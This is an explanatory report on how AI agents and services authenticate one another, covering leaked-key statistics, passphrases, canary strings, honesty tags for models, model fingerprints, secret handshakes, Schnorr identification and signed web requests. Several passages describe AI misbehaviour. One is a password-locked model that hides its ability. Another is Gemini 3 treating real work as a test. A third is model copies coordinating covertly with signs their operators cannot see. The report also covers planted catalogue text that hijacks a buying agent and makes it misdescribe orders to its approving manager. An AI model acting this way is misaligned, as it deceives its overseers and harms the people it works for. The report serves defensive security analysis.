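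OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, in which somebody collects a model's answers to train another model on them. According to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, some experts doubted this because nobody had shown what the thieves used the keys for. Their doubt seems reasonable, since a stolen key is equally useful to someone who only wants free access to a model. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they thought were stolen, and OpenAI restored the credits its customers had lost.

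### Counts of leaked secrets

Companies that search public code for credentials have published much larger numbers. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to a project) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The count covers passwords, keys and certificates in code written by people and by AI, so it is not a count of leaks by agents. It also includes credentials that no longer work.

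Public commits grew even faster, by about 43% to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. GitGuardian also counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, an increase of 81%. Part of this increase may come from better detection, because the company added many detectors for AI services during the year and could identify keys it would previously have classed as generic.

Apiiro, another security company, searched only for the settings file in which Claude Code saves approved commands. Cybernews reports that Apiiro found public copies in 103,617 repositories and that 1,994 of these, or about one in 52, exposed a total of 2,539 secrets. They included a production database password and the owner's password for a database of medical records. The one-in-52 rate applies only to repositories where the file was public, not to Claude Code users in general, most of whom presumably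 never publish it.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets and Apiiro sells software security products, so both benefit if customers are worried. Their counts could still be right, or even too low. Scanners mostly look for long random strings and the prefixes that providers put on their keys, and Apiiro warns that they often miss an ordinary word used as a password in a command.

Neither count comes with the holder-years needed to estimate *p*.

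### Does the coding assistant cause the leaks?

GitGuardian found that 3.2% of 2025 commits naming Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall. This comparison can't show that Claude Code caused the difference, because developers chose for themselves whether to use it. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) nevertheless attributes the difference to AI coding tools, saying they "doubled the rate of secret leaks". It is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor and does not represent the organisation's official view.

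The figures are also inconsistent. GitGuardian says that the rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human developers. But the yearly average of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, and a yearly average cannot be higher than the highest month. December's low rate should have pulled the average down further, since Claude Code commits had grown from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. GitGuardian may have counted the monthly and yearly figures differently. Until it explains the difference, it is safer to say that the rate was higher in the middle of the year than that it was double over the whole year.

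One possible explanation is size. From April, Claude Code commits had on average about twice as many lines as human ones. If every line is equally likely to contain a secret, a commit of double length should leak at a rate of

1 − (1 − 0.015)² ≈ 0.030

or 3.0%, which is close to the 3.2% that GitGuardian found. Its report is unclear about what happened next. It says in one place that the two kinds of commit had become about equally long by the end of the year, and in another that Claude Code's remained larger. If the lengths did even out, that could explain why the leak rates did too. Otherwise the models or the developers must have become more careful, and GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

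However, if developers commit more code at once because Claude Code writes it for them, the assistant still contributes to the extra leaks per commit, even if each line it writes is no more likely to leak a secret.

The people who used Claude Code may also have differed from other developers. The number of active developers on public GitHub grew by a third in 2025, and GitGuardian thinks that AI tools brought in many people without a background in software. Beginners who connect an app to several paid services have to handle many keys with little practice, and they might have leaked just as many without an assistant. The comparison also relies on a line in each commit that names Claude as co-author, which developers can remove, and the general figure of 1.5% includes commits that other AI tools helped to write.

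GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers control what they commit. That makes developers responsible for what they approve, but the assistant can still have caused a leak if the key would not have been in the commit without it. To measure this effect, researchers would have to assign similar tasks at random to developers with and without the assistant, and count the leaks per finished task.

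The evidence that the assistant helped cause the leaks is stronger in Apiiro's case, because Claude Code creates the file that contains the password. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program automatically tells Git, the software that tracks changes to code, to ignore the file, so developers must have created and published these copies by hand. According to Apiiro, this instruction applies only on the developer's own computer and is not copied with the project, so copies on other machines are unprotected. Cybernews also reports that Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets. In those cases, at least, the assistant probably helped both to write the secret down and to publish it. Cherny said that his team was looking for a way to prevent this.

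## Passphrases, reserved strings and other signs of recognition

Parties can also recognise each other without a credential from an issuer. Two owners can agree on a phrase for their agents, a developer can reserve a string for its own messages, and a company can train its model to answer an odd question in a way that no other model would. Such a sign is durable if it still works after the parties have used it, people have written about it and later models have learned it from their training data.

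### Agreed passphrases

Suppose the paper buyer and the wholesaler agree by telephone that every genuine order will contain the words "herons at the north gate". This costs nothing and needs no special software. But the phrase is a bearer token, so anyone who reads one order can copy the phrase into a forged one.

After a single order, the wholesaler, the mail provider and the companies that run the two agents' models all have the phrase. Including the buyer, that makes five organisations, probably with several logs each, and all five count as holders in the survival formula. If the buyer uses the same phrase with ten wholesalers, each using a different model company, the number rises to 23, and each wholesaler can pose as the buyer to the other nine.

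Which agent speaks first also matters. If the buyer's agent does, it may give the phrase to an impostor, as with a token, but if each agent waits for the other, they never start. The owners could agree on an opening phrase and a reply, but an impostor who hears the opening phrase from the buyer's agent can repeat it to the real wholesaler's agent and get the reply.

The owners could instead use each phrase once and cross it off a list, as SOE's agents destroyed their silk keys. A listener would then learn only a phrase that no longer works. At 200 orders a day, they would need 73,000 phrases a year, and the owners would have to guard the list like any other file of secrets.

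A model can also learn a passphrase in training, so the passphrase doesn't have to be stored in a separate file. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that answers maths questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Every copy of such a model responds to the same password, and changing it requires retraining the model.

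### How a phrase gets into training data

Somebody may eventually publish the phrase by sharing a chat log, pasting an order into a public bug report or describing the scheme in an article. AI developers train models on public web pages, and models can memorise text that is very rare in their training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) measured this with randomly chosen "canary" sequences. Models memorised rare sequences early in training, so training for too long was not the cause. This happened even when the model was much smaller than its training data. Stopping early and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, both failed to prevent it. Only differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model, removed the problem completely, but it made the models somewhat less useful.

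Two models with nearly the same accuracy differed significantly in how they memorised a canary, so a developer can't tell from a model's ordinary performance whether it has memorised somebody's passphrase.

The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the evidence on large ones is mixed. Developers who plant similar sequences in their own training data report little memorisation, while outside researchers have extracted training text from large models. A model is less likely to memorise a phrase that appeared once, on one page, than one that appeared on hundreds. But if it does memorise the phrase, deleting the page no longer protects it. A thief who never saw the page may get the phrase by prompting the model, so the owners have to agree on a new one.

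### Canary strings in benchmarks

Some strings are public by design. In 2022 the researchers behind BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced a unique string of hexadecimal digits to mark the tests and discussions of them. A model that has seen the answers in training will score too well, so the researchers wanted developers to remove every document containing the string from their training data. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, other benchmark makers adopted the idea, and many included the BIG-bench string in their own strings so that one filter would catch both.

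A thief gains nothing by copying a canary string, because it doesn't show who wrote a document. Publicity helps, because more developers learn what to filter. If developers don't filter, the scheme fails and their models may learn the string itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all reproduce the BIG-bench string, and so could two models from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

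Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string and uses other methods to find benchmark material. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this choice, saying that Google's filter catches benchmark questions whether or not the string is present. The post's author considers this approach weaker, because some unwanted documents are hard to find efficiently without the string. Both would prefer to use the two methods together, which seems right, since each catches documents the other misses. It is less clear how the string got into Anthropic's models, because the company's public statements suggest that it does filter by canary string.

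*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the string that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data. Blog posts about AI evaluation also contain the string, which weakens the inference because Gemini could have learned it from them. Either way, the result is discouraging for passphrases, because several models learned this string even though researchers had asked developers to keep it out of training. Developers won't be filtering for a passphrase like "herons at the north gate", although it would appear on far fewer pages.

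### Strings reserved for honest messages

A model may also need to recognise its developer. Developers routinely test models with made-up scenarios, so a model has reason to doubt a true message. Gemini 3 often treated ordinary work as a test. While editing a nonfiction newsletter dated November 2025, it reasoned that the date was in the future and the contents were fiction. Such doubts would be a serious obstacle for a developer making a genuine offer, such as paying a model to reveal that its goals differ from the developer's.

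In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that an AI company choose an "honesty string" and promise never to lie to a model when the string is in its context. The company would also promise never to deceive a model about which string it had chosen. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops the idea into a sample policy for an imaginary company. It replaces the single string with a pair of tags, placed before and after the honest statement to show which words the promise covers.

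Leakage into training data helps this scheme, because models are supposed to learn about the tags from public discussion. The promise therefore doesn't apply to pre-training, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, where people may have written the tags next to false statements. The tags can be public, but the scheme requires that only the developer's authorised staff can put them in front of a working model.

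The developer therefore has to stop customers, most employees and internal tools from writing the tags. Forethought's draft reserves them for a few administrators and makes the security team responsible for stopping anyone else from using them, mainly by filtering all other input. The filter should also catch near copies with different spacing or capitals, and the developer should train the model to tell these from the real tags. Finnveden admits that some employees would have enough access to bypass the filter. A filter also can't stop a customer from trying to persuade the model that a different string is the real one, so Finnveden suggests training models to be sceptical of such claims.

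The filter has to be extremely good, because honest uses would be rare. If administrators use the tags *g* times a year, other people try to use them *a* times and the filter misses a fraction *f* of those attempts, the share of tagged messages that are genuine is

g / (g + fa)

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses a tag 100 times and others try to forge it a million times. A filter that misses one attempt in 10,000 lets 100 forgeries through, so a model should give a tagged message only a 50% chance of being genuine. For that chance to reach 99%, the filter could miss only one attempt in a million. More frequent genuine use would also improve the odds, but then models might take the absence of tags as a sign that the developer was lying. Forethought wants to reserve the tags for rare occasions and says that their absence should not normally count as evidence of deception.

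Finnveden thinks it is fine for the string to become widely known, because the filter would still remove it from customers' messages. Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags, which would give models more evidence that the policy is real but would also help anyone who found a way past the filter. Under the draft, the company logs every authorised use and every unauthorised use it discovers, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter. If enforcement is weak, the company has to train its models to know that.

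The draft does not explain how to replace the tags after serious misuse. Replacement would probably be slow, because models learn the tags in training and older models would still accept the old tags. The scheme also fails if a thief copies a model's weights or the developer publishes them, since whoever runs the copy can leave out the filter. Customers allowed to fine-tune a model could probably train the protections away.

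Forethought considered keeping the string secret and publishing only its hash, so that a model could check a string against the hash without outsiders knowing the string in advance. But a language model can't easily calculate a hash by itself, so it would need an external tool, and the developer whose honesty is in question could tamper with that tool. Finnveden sees the same difficulty with a private key, and guesses that protecting the tool would be about as hard as filtering the string. Tretyakov's *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* describes software that checks a signature before text enters the model's context. This would stop outsiders who knew the string but had no signing key, although the model would still have to trust the software.

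Even with a perfect filter, the tags show only that the developer wrote the message. A model would need other evidence that the developer keeps its promises, and Finnveden hopes that public commitments and a long record of honesty could provide it.

### Fingerprints trained into a model

A company whose model weights have been copied may suspect that another company's service runs on them. To check, it can use a model fingerprint, usually a set of secret question and answer pairs that it trained into the model in advance. The company asks the service these questions and looks for answers that an unrelated model would almost never give. A match identifies the model but not a particular agent, since every agent running on the model has the same fingerprint.

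Researchers report the fingerprint success rate, the share of secret questions that produce the expected answer. *PREE* (2025) reports rates above 92% for its own method. Further training usually lowers the rate, and a thief may well train a stolen model further even without knowing about the fingerprint. After such training, PREE's rate stayed above 50%, while the rates for two older methods fell towards zero.

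The two older methods, HashChain and Instructional Fingerprinting, also proved fragile in other tests. *EverTracer* (2025) further trained fingerprinted models on sets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. HashChain's success rate fell to nearly 0%, and Instructional Fingerprinting's fell to 0% in some tests on two Llama models. In *KinGuard* (2026), further training erased the HashChain fingerprint (there called Chain&Hash) entirely.

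Newer methods seem to last longer. KinGuard trains a body of connected knowledge into the model instead of isolated pairs, and it still succeeded 100% of the time when the researchers deleted a tenth of the characters in its questions. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after further training. The fingerprints also survived quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely.

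Each of these papers tests its authors' own method, so the best figures need independent confirmation. The poor results for older methods also need it, because they come from papers that present competing methods. Surviving ordinary training is also easier than surviving a deliberate attack. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that made the trained-in answers fail completely.

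A success rate of 50% can still be enough. If the pairs survive independently, the chance that at least one of ten questions gets the right answer is

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 0.999

But the pairs may not be independent, because the same training affects all of them. If it erases every pair at once, asking more questions won't help.

Each test also reveals its questions to the operator of the suspect service, who can log them with their answers, block them and look for others like them. An owner who has 100 pairs and uses ten new pairs in each test can therefore run only ten tests. The owner may also have to show a pair to a court or publish it to convince other people. A match on that pair would then prove little, because anyone could train an unrelated model to give the same answer, and a later model might learn it from a web page about the case, as several models learned the BIG-bench string. The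 owner can train new pairs into the next version of the model, but not into a copy that a thief already has.

Some methods avoid this drawback by using no secret pairs. *SetPrint* (2026) alters a set of queries in small ways and compares how two models' answers change. The owner trains nothing into the model, so there is no planted answer to leak or erase. But related models tend to respond alike. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which also compares responses to altered queries, lists distinguishing models of the same family as one of the main remaining problems. Even a perfect method of this kind would not protect account 0417 from an impostor who used the same model as the buyer.

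### Whether models recognise their own output

If a model could recognise its own writing, its copies might be able to identify one another without an agreed sign. In 2026, researchers tested a related ability by altering conversation records and checking whether models noticed that some of the words attributed to them were not their own. The ability was shallow and varied between models, and they rarely mentioned the changes unprompted. Recent Claude models were fairly good at detecting the changes when asked.

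A model can notice a foreign sentence in its own conversation more easily than it can identify the author of a stranger's e-mail, because it can compare the sentence with the rest of the conversation. Like a model's fingerprint, its style would also be weak proof of identity, because a thief can rent the same model. Recognising style would be more useful as a warning, for example if the buyer's agent found a note in its memory file that it probably hadn't written. Copies of a model could also coordinate covertly using signs that they recognise but their operators don't, so operators have a reason to look for such signs.

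### Secret handshakes

Whoever gives a passphrase first risks revealing it to an outsider. Showing a certificate to a stranger carries a similar risk, because it reveals which organisation the holder belongs to. *Secret Handshakes from Pairing-Based Key Agreements* (Balfanz, Durfee and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a CIA agent who will reveal her affiliation only to a genuine CIA server, while the server will reveal its own only to a genuine agent. The paper's solution lets both sides check membership without either having to reveal it first.

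An administrator chooses a secret number *s* for the group. Each member gets a pseudonym *id* and a private value s·H(id), where H turns the pseudonym into a point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object that many modern cryptographic systems use. The scheme also needs a pairing, a function *e* of two points such that e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab). When Alice and Bob meet, they exchange pseudonyms and fresh random numbers. Alice combines her private value with Bob's pseudonym, and Bob does the reverse:

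e(s·H(id_A), H(id_B)) = e(H(id_A), H(id_B))^s = e(H(id_A), s·H(id_B))

Both parties compute the same number without sending it. Each then sends a hash of that number, the pseudonyms and the random numbers. The two hashes also include different labels, so an impostor can't pass by sending back the hash it has just received. If either hash is wrong, the handshake fails.

Two members learn that they belong to the same group and get a shared key for the rest of their conversation. They don't have to learn each other's names, because only the administrator knows who has which pseudonym. The administrator can also include a role in the calculation, so that a member can reveal herself only to, say, an air marshal.

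A non-member learns nothing about the other party's group, because the other party's messages look random to anyone without a private value from that group. *Secret Handshakes from CA-Oblivious Encryption* (Castelluccia, Jarecki and Tsudik, 2004) describes another version of the handshake with the same goal, that an outsider can't detect membership even by taking part. An eavesdropper can see that a handshake took place but can't tell from it whether it succeeded. If the two parties keep talking afterwards, it probably did, and if only one group uses the method, taking part is enough to reveal a member.

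The calculation resembles the one in HDCP, which failed once somebody had the keys of about 40 devices. But Balfanz and colleagues prove, under the standard assumption that certain calculations are infeasible, that members who pool their private values can't impersonate any other member. Their handshake took 2.2 seconds on a desktop computer of the time with keys of ordinary strength, and they expected faster versions.

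Members can safely repeat the handshake because each run depends on fresh random numbers. A model that has learned the method from the 2003 paper still can't perform it without a member's private value, so publishing the method is also safe. But Bob can't use the record of a handshake to prove to others that Alice is a member, because he could have produced the whole exchange by himself. That protects Alice if Bob's secrets leak later, but a wholesaler who may need to prove that a customer placed an order needs signatures instead.

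None of this protects against a disloyal member. He has a genuine private value, so every handshake succeeds, and he can tell an outsider whom he has met or share the value itself. As with leaks, the risk grows with the number of members.

The design does limit the damage. The administrator can look up the pseudonym from a suspicious handshake, find out whose value the impostor used and tell the other members to refuse that pseudonym, whereas with one shared group key nobody could tell which member had leaked it. Members need an up-to-date list of refused pseudonyms for this to work, so Balfanz and colleagues also suggest private values that expire after a short time. But the administrator needs a reason to suspect a particular handshake, and a member who secretly keeps a list of the people he meets performs the same handshakes as a loyal one.

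An AI agent can become a disloyal member without its owner's knowledge. If the agent can read its private value, a planted sentence may cause it to send the value to a stranger. If separate software holds the value and performs the handshake, the agent can't disclose the value, but a planted sentence may still cause it to report which of the agents it has met are members.

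## Proving identity without revealing the secret

In a secret handshake, each party proves something about a private value without sending it. Most services need a simpler version, such as the wholesaler's agent checking that an order comes from whoever holds the private key for account 0417. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has standardised several ways to do this. These methods make a copied message much less useful to a thief, but they protect less against a thief who can get the genuine agent to sign.

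### Challenge and response with a key pair

With a key pair, the buyer's agent signs the seller's fresh challenge together with the order. The seller's agent checks the signature with the public key for 0417 and marks the challenge as used, so a second answer to it will fail. The buyer's agent should also sign the seller's address. Otherwise, a dishonest seller could get a challenge from a competitor, pass it to the buyer's agent as its own, and use the signed answer to order from the competitor in the buyer's name.

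### Schnorr identification

In 1989 the German mathematician Claus Schnorr published a protocol for proving that you have a private key without revealing it. It uses remainders after division, written "mod". The numbers in the example below are far too small to be secure, but the steps are the same with large ones.

Everybody knows the prime p = 23, the base g = 2 and the number q = 11. The powers of 2 mod 23 repeat after 11 steps, because 2^11 = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, so exponents matter only mod 11. The buyer's agent has the private key x = 7. Its public key is

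y = g^x mod p = 128 mod 23 = 13

Anyone could find the 7 by trying all 11 exponents. But when p has 3,072 bits, a common size, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover x from y.

The agent first chooses a secret random number, k = 4, and sends the commitment t = g^k mod p = 16. The wholesaler replies with a random challenge, c = 3. The agent then sends

s = k + cx mod q = 4 + 21 mod 11 = 3

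and the wholesaler checks that g^s equals t · y^c mod p. The left side is 2^3 = 8. The right side is 16 × 13^3, which also leaves 8. The two sides agree because g^(k + cx) is the same as g^k multiplied by (g^x)^c.

The eavesdropper has seen 16, 3 and 3. The answer s = 3 fits every possible key *x*, each with a different *k*, so *k* hides the key. Finding *k* from the commitment would require solving the same hard problem as finding the key itself.

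He could even have written a convincing record without the agent. If he picks s = 5 and c = 2 first, he can calculate that t = 4 makes the check succeed, with 9 on both sides. So he learns nothing about *x* from a record of a real exchange that he couldn't have worked out alone, provided the wholesaler chose the challenge at random. In a live exchange he can't work backwards, because he has to send the commitment before he sees the challenge. He could guess the challenge in advance, but he would be right only one time in 11, and practically never with 128-bit challenges.

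### A random number used twice

The protocol fails completely if the agent uses the same *k* twice. Suppose it sends the commitment 16 again and the wholesaler's challenge is now c = 5. The answer is

s = 4 + 35 mod 11 = 6

The eavesdropper notices the repeated commitment and subtracts one answer from the other, which removes *k*:

x = (6 − 3) / (5 − 3) mod 11 = 7

Dividing 3 by 2 here means finding the number that, when multiplied by 2, leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 11. That number is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14. The attacker now has the private key and can pose as the buyer until somebody replaces it. If he can predict *k*, he needs only one answer, because x = (s − k)/c mod q.

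A designer can't remove this weakness without weakening the proof. The wholesaler can trust the protocol because anyone who can answer two different challenges to one commitment can calculate *x*, and so in effect has the key.

An operator might start fifty agents from one saved copy of a running machine. If the copy includes the random number generator's state, two agents could choose the same *k* while signing with the same key. Many modern signature schemes avoid this by calculating *k* from the private key and the message, so different messages give different values.

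Schnorr's protocol becomes a signature if the agent replaces the wholesaler's challenge with a hash of the commitment and the message *m*, c = H(t, m). The agent still can't choose the commitment to suit the challenge, because any change to *t* also changes *c*. The agent can sign an order without waiting for a reply, but the wholesaler no longer contributes a fresh challenge, so the signed text must include something else to prevent replay.

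### Signed web requests

Websites mostly recognise automated visitors by internet address or by self-reported name, which any other program can copy. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026) propose that these visitors sign each request instead. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is developing the proposal.

The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request contains that address, a signature and a list of what the signature covers. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature. The web address serves as the agent's identifier, so the operator can replace a key without losing its reputation. The website and the operator may never have dealt with each other, so they can't rely on a shared secret.

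The signature must cover the website's domain name or the full address of the page, as well as the address of the agent's keys, a fingerprint of the key, and the times of creation and expiry. If it covers only the domain, it can leave out the page and the method (whether the request fetches or submits something). It doesn't have to cover the content of the request either. Meunier and Major explain that most automated requests only fetch pages, and that signing the content would force every agent to assemble it in full before sending it.

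The proposal recommends that a signature expire within 24 hours, and warns that until then a signature covering only the domain is valid for any request to that domain. If the wholesaler accepted orders on this signature alone, a thief who copied one order for paper could order anything until the signature expired. Such a signature is in effect a bearer token that works at one wholesaler. This may be acceptable for a program that reads public web pages, the proposal's main intended use, but it is a poor way to approve purchases.

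The buyer's agent can use the same format more safely by also signing the method, the page, a hash of the order and a number that the wholesaler accepts only once. A thief could then only resend the same order, which the wholesaler would reject because it keeps a record of used numbers. If the wholesaler has several servers, they must share one record and check and update it in a single step. Otherwise they could accept two copies that arrive together.

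A shorter signature life also helps against thieves who find old requests in a log. If the buyer's 200 daily orders are evenly spread and each signature lasts 24 hours, a thief who copies the log at any moment gets about 200 live signatures. If each lasts one minute, the thief has about a one-in-seven chance of getting a live signature.

The wholesaler must also look up each key together with the address that published it. Meunier and Major describe how a thief can impersonate the buyer if the wholesaler searches by key alone. The thief publishes his own key at his own address, signs a request with it and names the buyer's address in that request. The wholesaler recognises the key and attributes the order to the buyer. The buyer can't detect this because the wholesaler never fetches the buyer's keys.

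The Web Bot Auth group published its first version of the proposal on 1 September 2026. It is a working draft that the group can still change or abandon, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The proposal builds on a published standard that sets the general format for signing web requests. A related draft covers programs that call one another inside and between companies. Sheffer (2026) announced version 03 of that draft in April, with signatures that protect a request even when equipment along the way decrypts the traffic.

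### Tokens bound to a key

Many services already use access tokens and would rather improve them than replace them. A key-bound token works only with a private key, so a thief who copies just the token can't use it.

An agent can prove its identity without revealing its secret by using mutual TLS. In an ordinary secure web connection, only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent presents one too, and proves that it holds the private key by signing the opening exchange, which includes fresh random values from both sides. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) lets an issuer tie a token to that certificate. The wholesaler then accepts the token only over a connection made with the same certificate.

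The connection protects everything sent through it, although the agent doesn't sign individual orders. At a large wholesaler, the connection may end at a machine that distributes traffic among many servers. The servers then have to trust that machine's report of which certificate the agent used.

The other way is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues designed for programs that can't easily use mutual TLS (*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, 2023). The agent creates a key pair and shows the issuer that it holds the private key. The issuer then ties the token to the public key. With each order, the agent sends the token and a newly signed proof, which covers the HTTP method, the web address without its query string, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The wholesaler can also require the proof to include a nonce, a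 recent value that the wholesaler chose.

The proof doesn't cover the order. Fett and colleagues left it out to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on the secure connection to protect it. A thief who copies the token and proof could attach them to a different order, as long as he sent it to the same address before the proof expired. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting a proof for only seconds or minutes. They also recommend that, where possible, the server reject any proof whose identifier it has seen before, which stops the thief unless his order arrives first.

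| Method | IETF standing | What the buyer's agent signs | What a thief can do with a copied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Published standard, 2012 | Nothing | Place any order 0417 may place until the token expires |
| Web Bot Auth, domain only | Working draft, 2026 | Domain, address of its keys, key fingerprint, times | Place any such order at this wholesaler, for up to 24 hours if the buyer follows the recommendation |
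| Web Bot Auth, with order and one-time number | Working draft, 2026 | The above, plus method, page, order and number | Nothing, if the wholesaler has recorded the number |
| Mutual TLS | Proposed Standard, 2020 | The opening of the connection | Nothing without the private key |
| DPoP | Proposed Standard, 2023 | Method, address, time, identifier, token | Place a different order for seconds or minutes, unless the wholesaler has recorded the identifier |

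A Proposed Standard is the first formal level of an IETF standard, and many widely used protocols never move beyond it. Zitadel, which sells identity software, states in *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)* that the IETF's security advice for access tokens recommends both mutual TLS and DPoP. Either would have made the session tokens in Okta's support files useless to the intruder, because the files would have contained the tokens and perhaps some expired proofs, but not the private keys needed to use them.

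Without a nonce from the wholesaler, whoever controls the agent can tell it to sign DPoP proofs with future dates. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a bank computer, takes them home and uses them later, outside the bank's audit controls. Those proofs don't show that he has the key when he uses them. If each proof must include an unpredictable nonce from the wholesaler, nobody can prepare one in advance. The wholesaler can send the next nonce with its reply to the previous order, so this needn't slow orders down.

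### Keys that stay in hardware

All these methods fail if a thief copies the private key, and an agent that can read its key may be tricked into sending it to the thief. An operator can prevent this by putting the key in a security chip that signs on request but never releases the key. People already do this with passkeys, which are key pairs that each work for one website. The browser determines which site a signature is for, so a fake site that fools a user can't get a signature that works on the real one. But each use of a passkey needs a human gesture, such as touching a fingerprint sensor, so an agent working alone can't use one.

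*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes an equivalent for agents. A separate program, the authenticator, runs outside the agent's reach and keeps a different key for each agent and service. On a laptop, it would use the built-in security chip, and in the cloud, it would use a protected environment that other software can't read. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so a model that mistakes a fake site for the wholesaler can't name the wholesaler in a request to that site.

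Before the agent starts work, the purchasing manager uses her own passkey to sign a mandate. It lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need her approval each time and when the mandate expires. When the agent tries to order paper, the authenticator checks the order against the mandate. If the order needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the manager's phone, and her approval covers only that order. The authenticator then signs the action, the address, the wholesaler's challenge, a hash of the mandate and a counter. The wholesaler checks the signed data and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

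Each signature also includes a rating of how well the hardware protects the key. The scale runs from 0, for a key kept in software, to 3, for hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A wholesaler could require at least level 2 for large orders without understanding every manufacturer's chips.

Ganesan has not built the full system, so there are no measurements of its speed, cost or usability. He checked the design against five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and judged that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. In one of the three, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Keys held in hardware would have left no credential files to collect. But he also used these incidents to identify the problems the design addresses, so it was likely to do well against them.

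The design's weakest point may be the check that determines which programs the authenticator signs for. Hardware stops an intruder from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. The authenticator therefore signs only for programs descended from a process that it started. Ganesan acknowledges that this is a software check and that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat it. A malicious installation script might not need those rights, because a script run by the agent descends from the agent and would seem to pass the check. The mandate would still limit what the script could order.

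The counter could also lead a wholesaler to cut off a genuine customer. The wholesaler is supposed to revoke a key if the counter fails to increase, because this suggests that somebody has copied the key. But if the agent sends two requests at almost the same time and they arrive in the wrong order, the second to arrive will have the lower number.

Ganesan lists other limits. He has no formal security proof, and services might use the hardware evidence to recognise the same device elsewhere. The system also depends on chip makers and on services agreeing to accept it. People may also approve requests without reading them.

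### Relayed challenges

Even if a thief can't copy the key, he can pass the wholesaler's challenge to the agent that holds the key. Suppose he runs a copy of the wholesaler's website and gets the buyer's agent to visit it. At the same time, he contacts the real wholesaler and claims to be 0417. In Schnorr's protocol, he forwards the agent's commitment (16) to the wholesaler, the wholesaler's challenge (3) to the agent, and the agent's answer (3) to the wholesaler. The check succeeds, and a fresh challenge doesn't prevent this because he relays it immediately.

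The agent can prevent this by signing the address of the site it is connected to. The thief then gets a signature containing his own site's address, which the wholesaler rejects. Web Bot Auth and DPoP both require the domain or address in the signed text. Trusted software has to fill in the address, as in Ganesan's design, because a model that mistakes the fake site for the real one might write the wholesaler's address instead.

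This defence also assumes that the thief can't get a false certificate for the wholesaler's domain, as the DigiNotar intruder could have done. Mutual TLS resists a relay even then, because the agent signs details of its connection to the thief, and these differ from the details of the thief's connection to the wholesaler.

Contactless cards have no web address to sign, but a reader can measure how long a card takes to answer. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a relay to a card 150 metres away adds at least one microsecond for the round trip. This test is almost useless on the internet, because genuine response times vary by several milliseconds, and in one millisecond a signal could travel to a thief 150 kilometres away and back.

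None of these methods stops a thief who controls software on the agent's own machine, because he can send orders over the agent's genuine connection without relaying anything.

### Genuine signatures on harmful orders

A thief may be able to redirect an order without controlling the machine. A sentence planted in a supplier's catalogue might persuade the buyer's agent to have forty boxes sent to a new address. The order would then pass every check, because the agent signs it with the right key, for the right wholesaler, in answer to a fresh challenge.

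Fett and colleagues discuss the same problem in web browsers, where hostile code in a web page can't take a key out of secure storage but can use it while the page is open. They conclude that there is probably no feasible defence at the level of DPoP except keeping the hostile code out. Keeping hostile text away from an agent is harder, because the agent has to read catalogues to do its work.

The company can limit what a signature can do. With a limit of only ten boxes per order, a hijacked agent that placed 200 orders a day could still order 2,000 boxes. A limit on the daily total would cap the loss. The manager could also approve every order, but at 20 seconds each, 200 orders would take her more than an hour a day, and she would probably soon stop reading them. Asking her only about unusual orders, such as those to a new address, is more practical. That would catch most thieves who want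 the paper for themselves, but not a supplier whose planted text makes the agent choose its expensive paper over a cheaper brand.

The approval message must show the order that the authenticator will sign. If the agent writes the message, a planted sentence can make the agent describe an order to send forty boxes to a stranger as the usual delivery.

Somebody who steals the device, or takes over the server that contains the security chip, can likewise use the key without copying it. Unlike someone with a copy, he can sign only while he controls the device, and unpredictable nonces stop him from preparing signatures for later. A PIN or fingerprint can protect a laptop, but a server that works overnight has to sign without anyone present. In Ganesan's design, the thief could place ordinary orders until the company noticed the theft and the wholesaler stopped accepting the key. He couldn't approve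 unusual orders if the manager's passkey was on her phone, but if she kept it on the stolen laptop, he would only need to unlock it.

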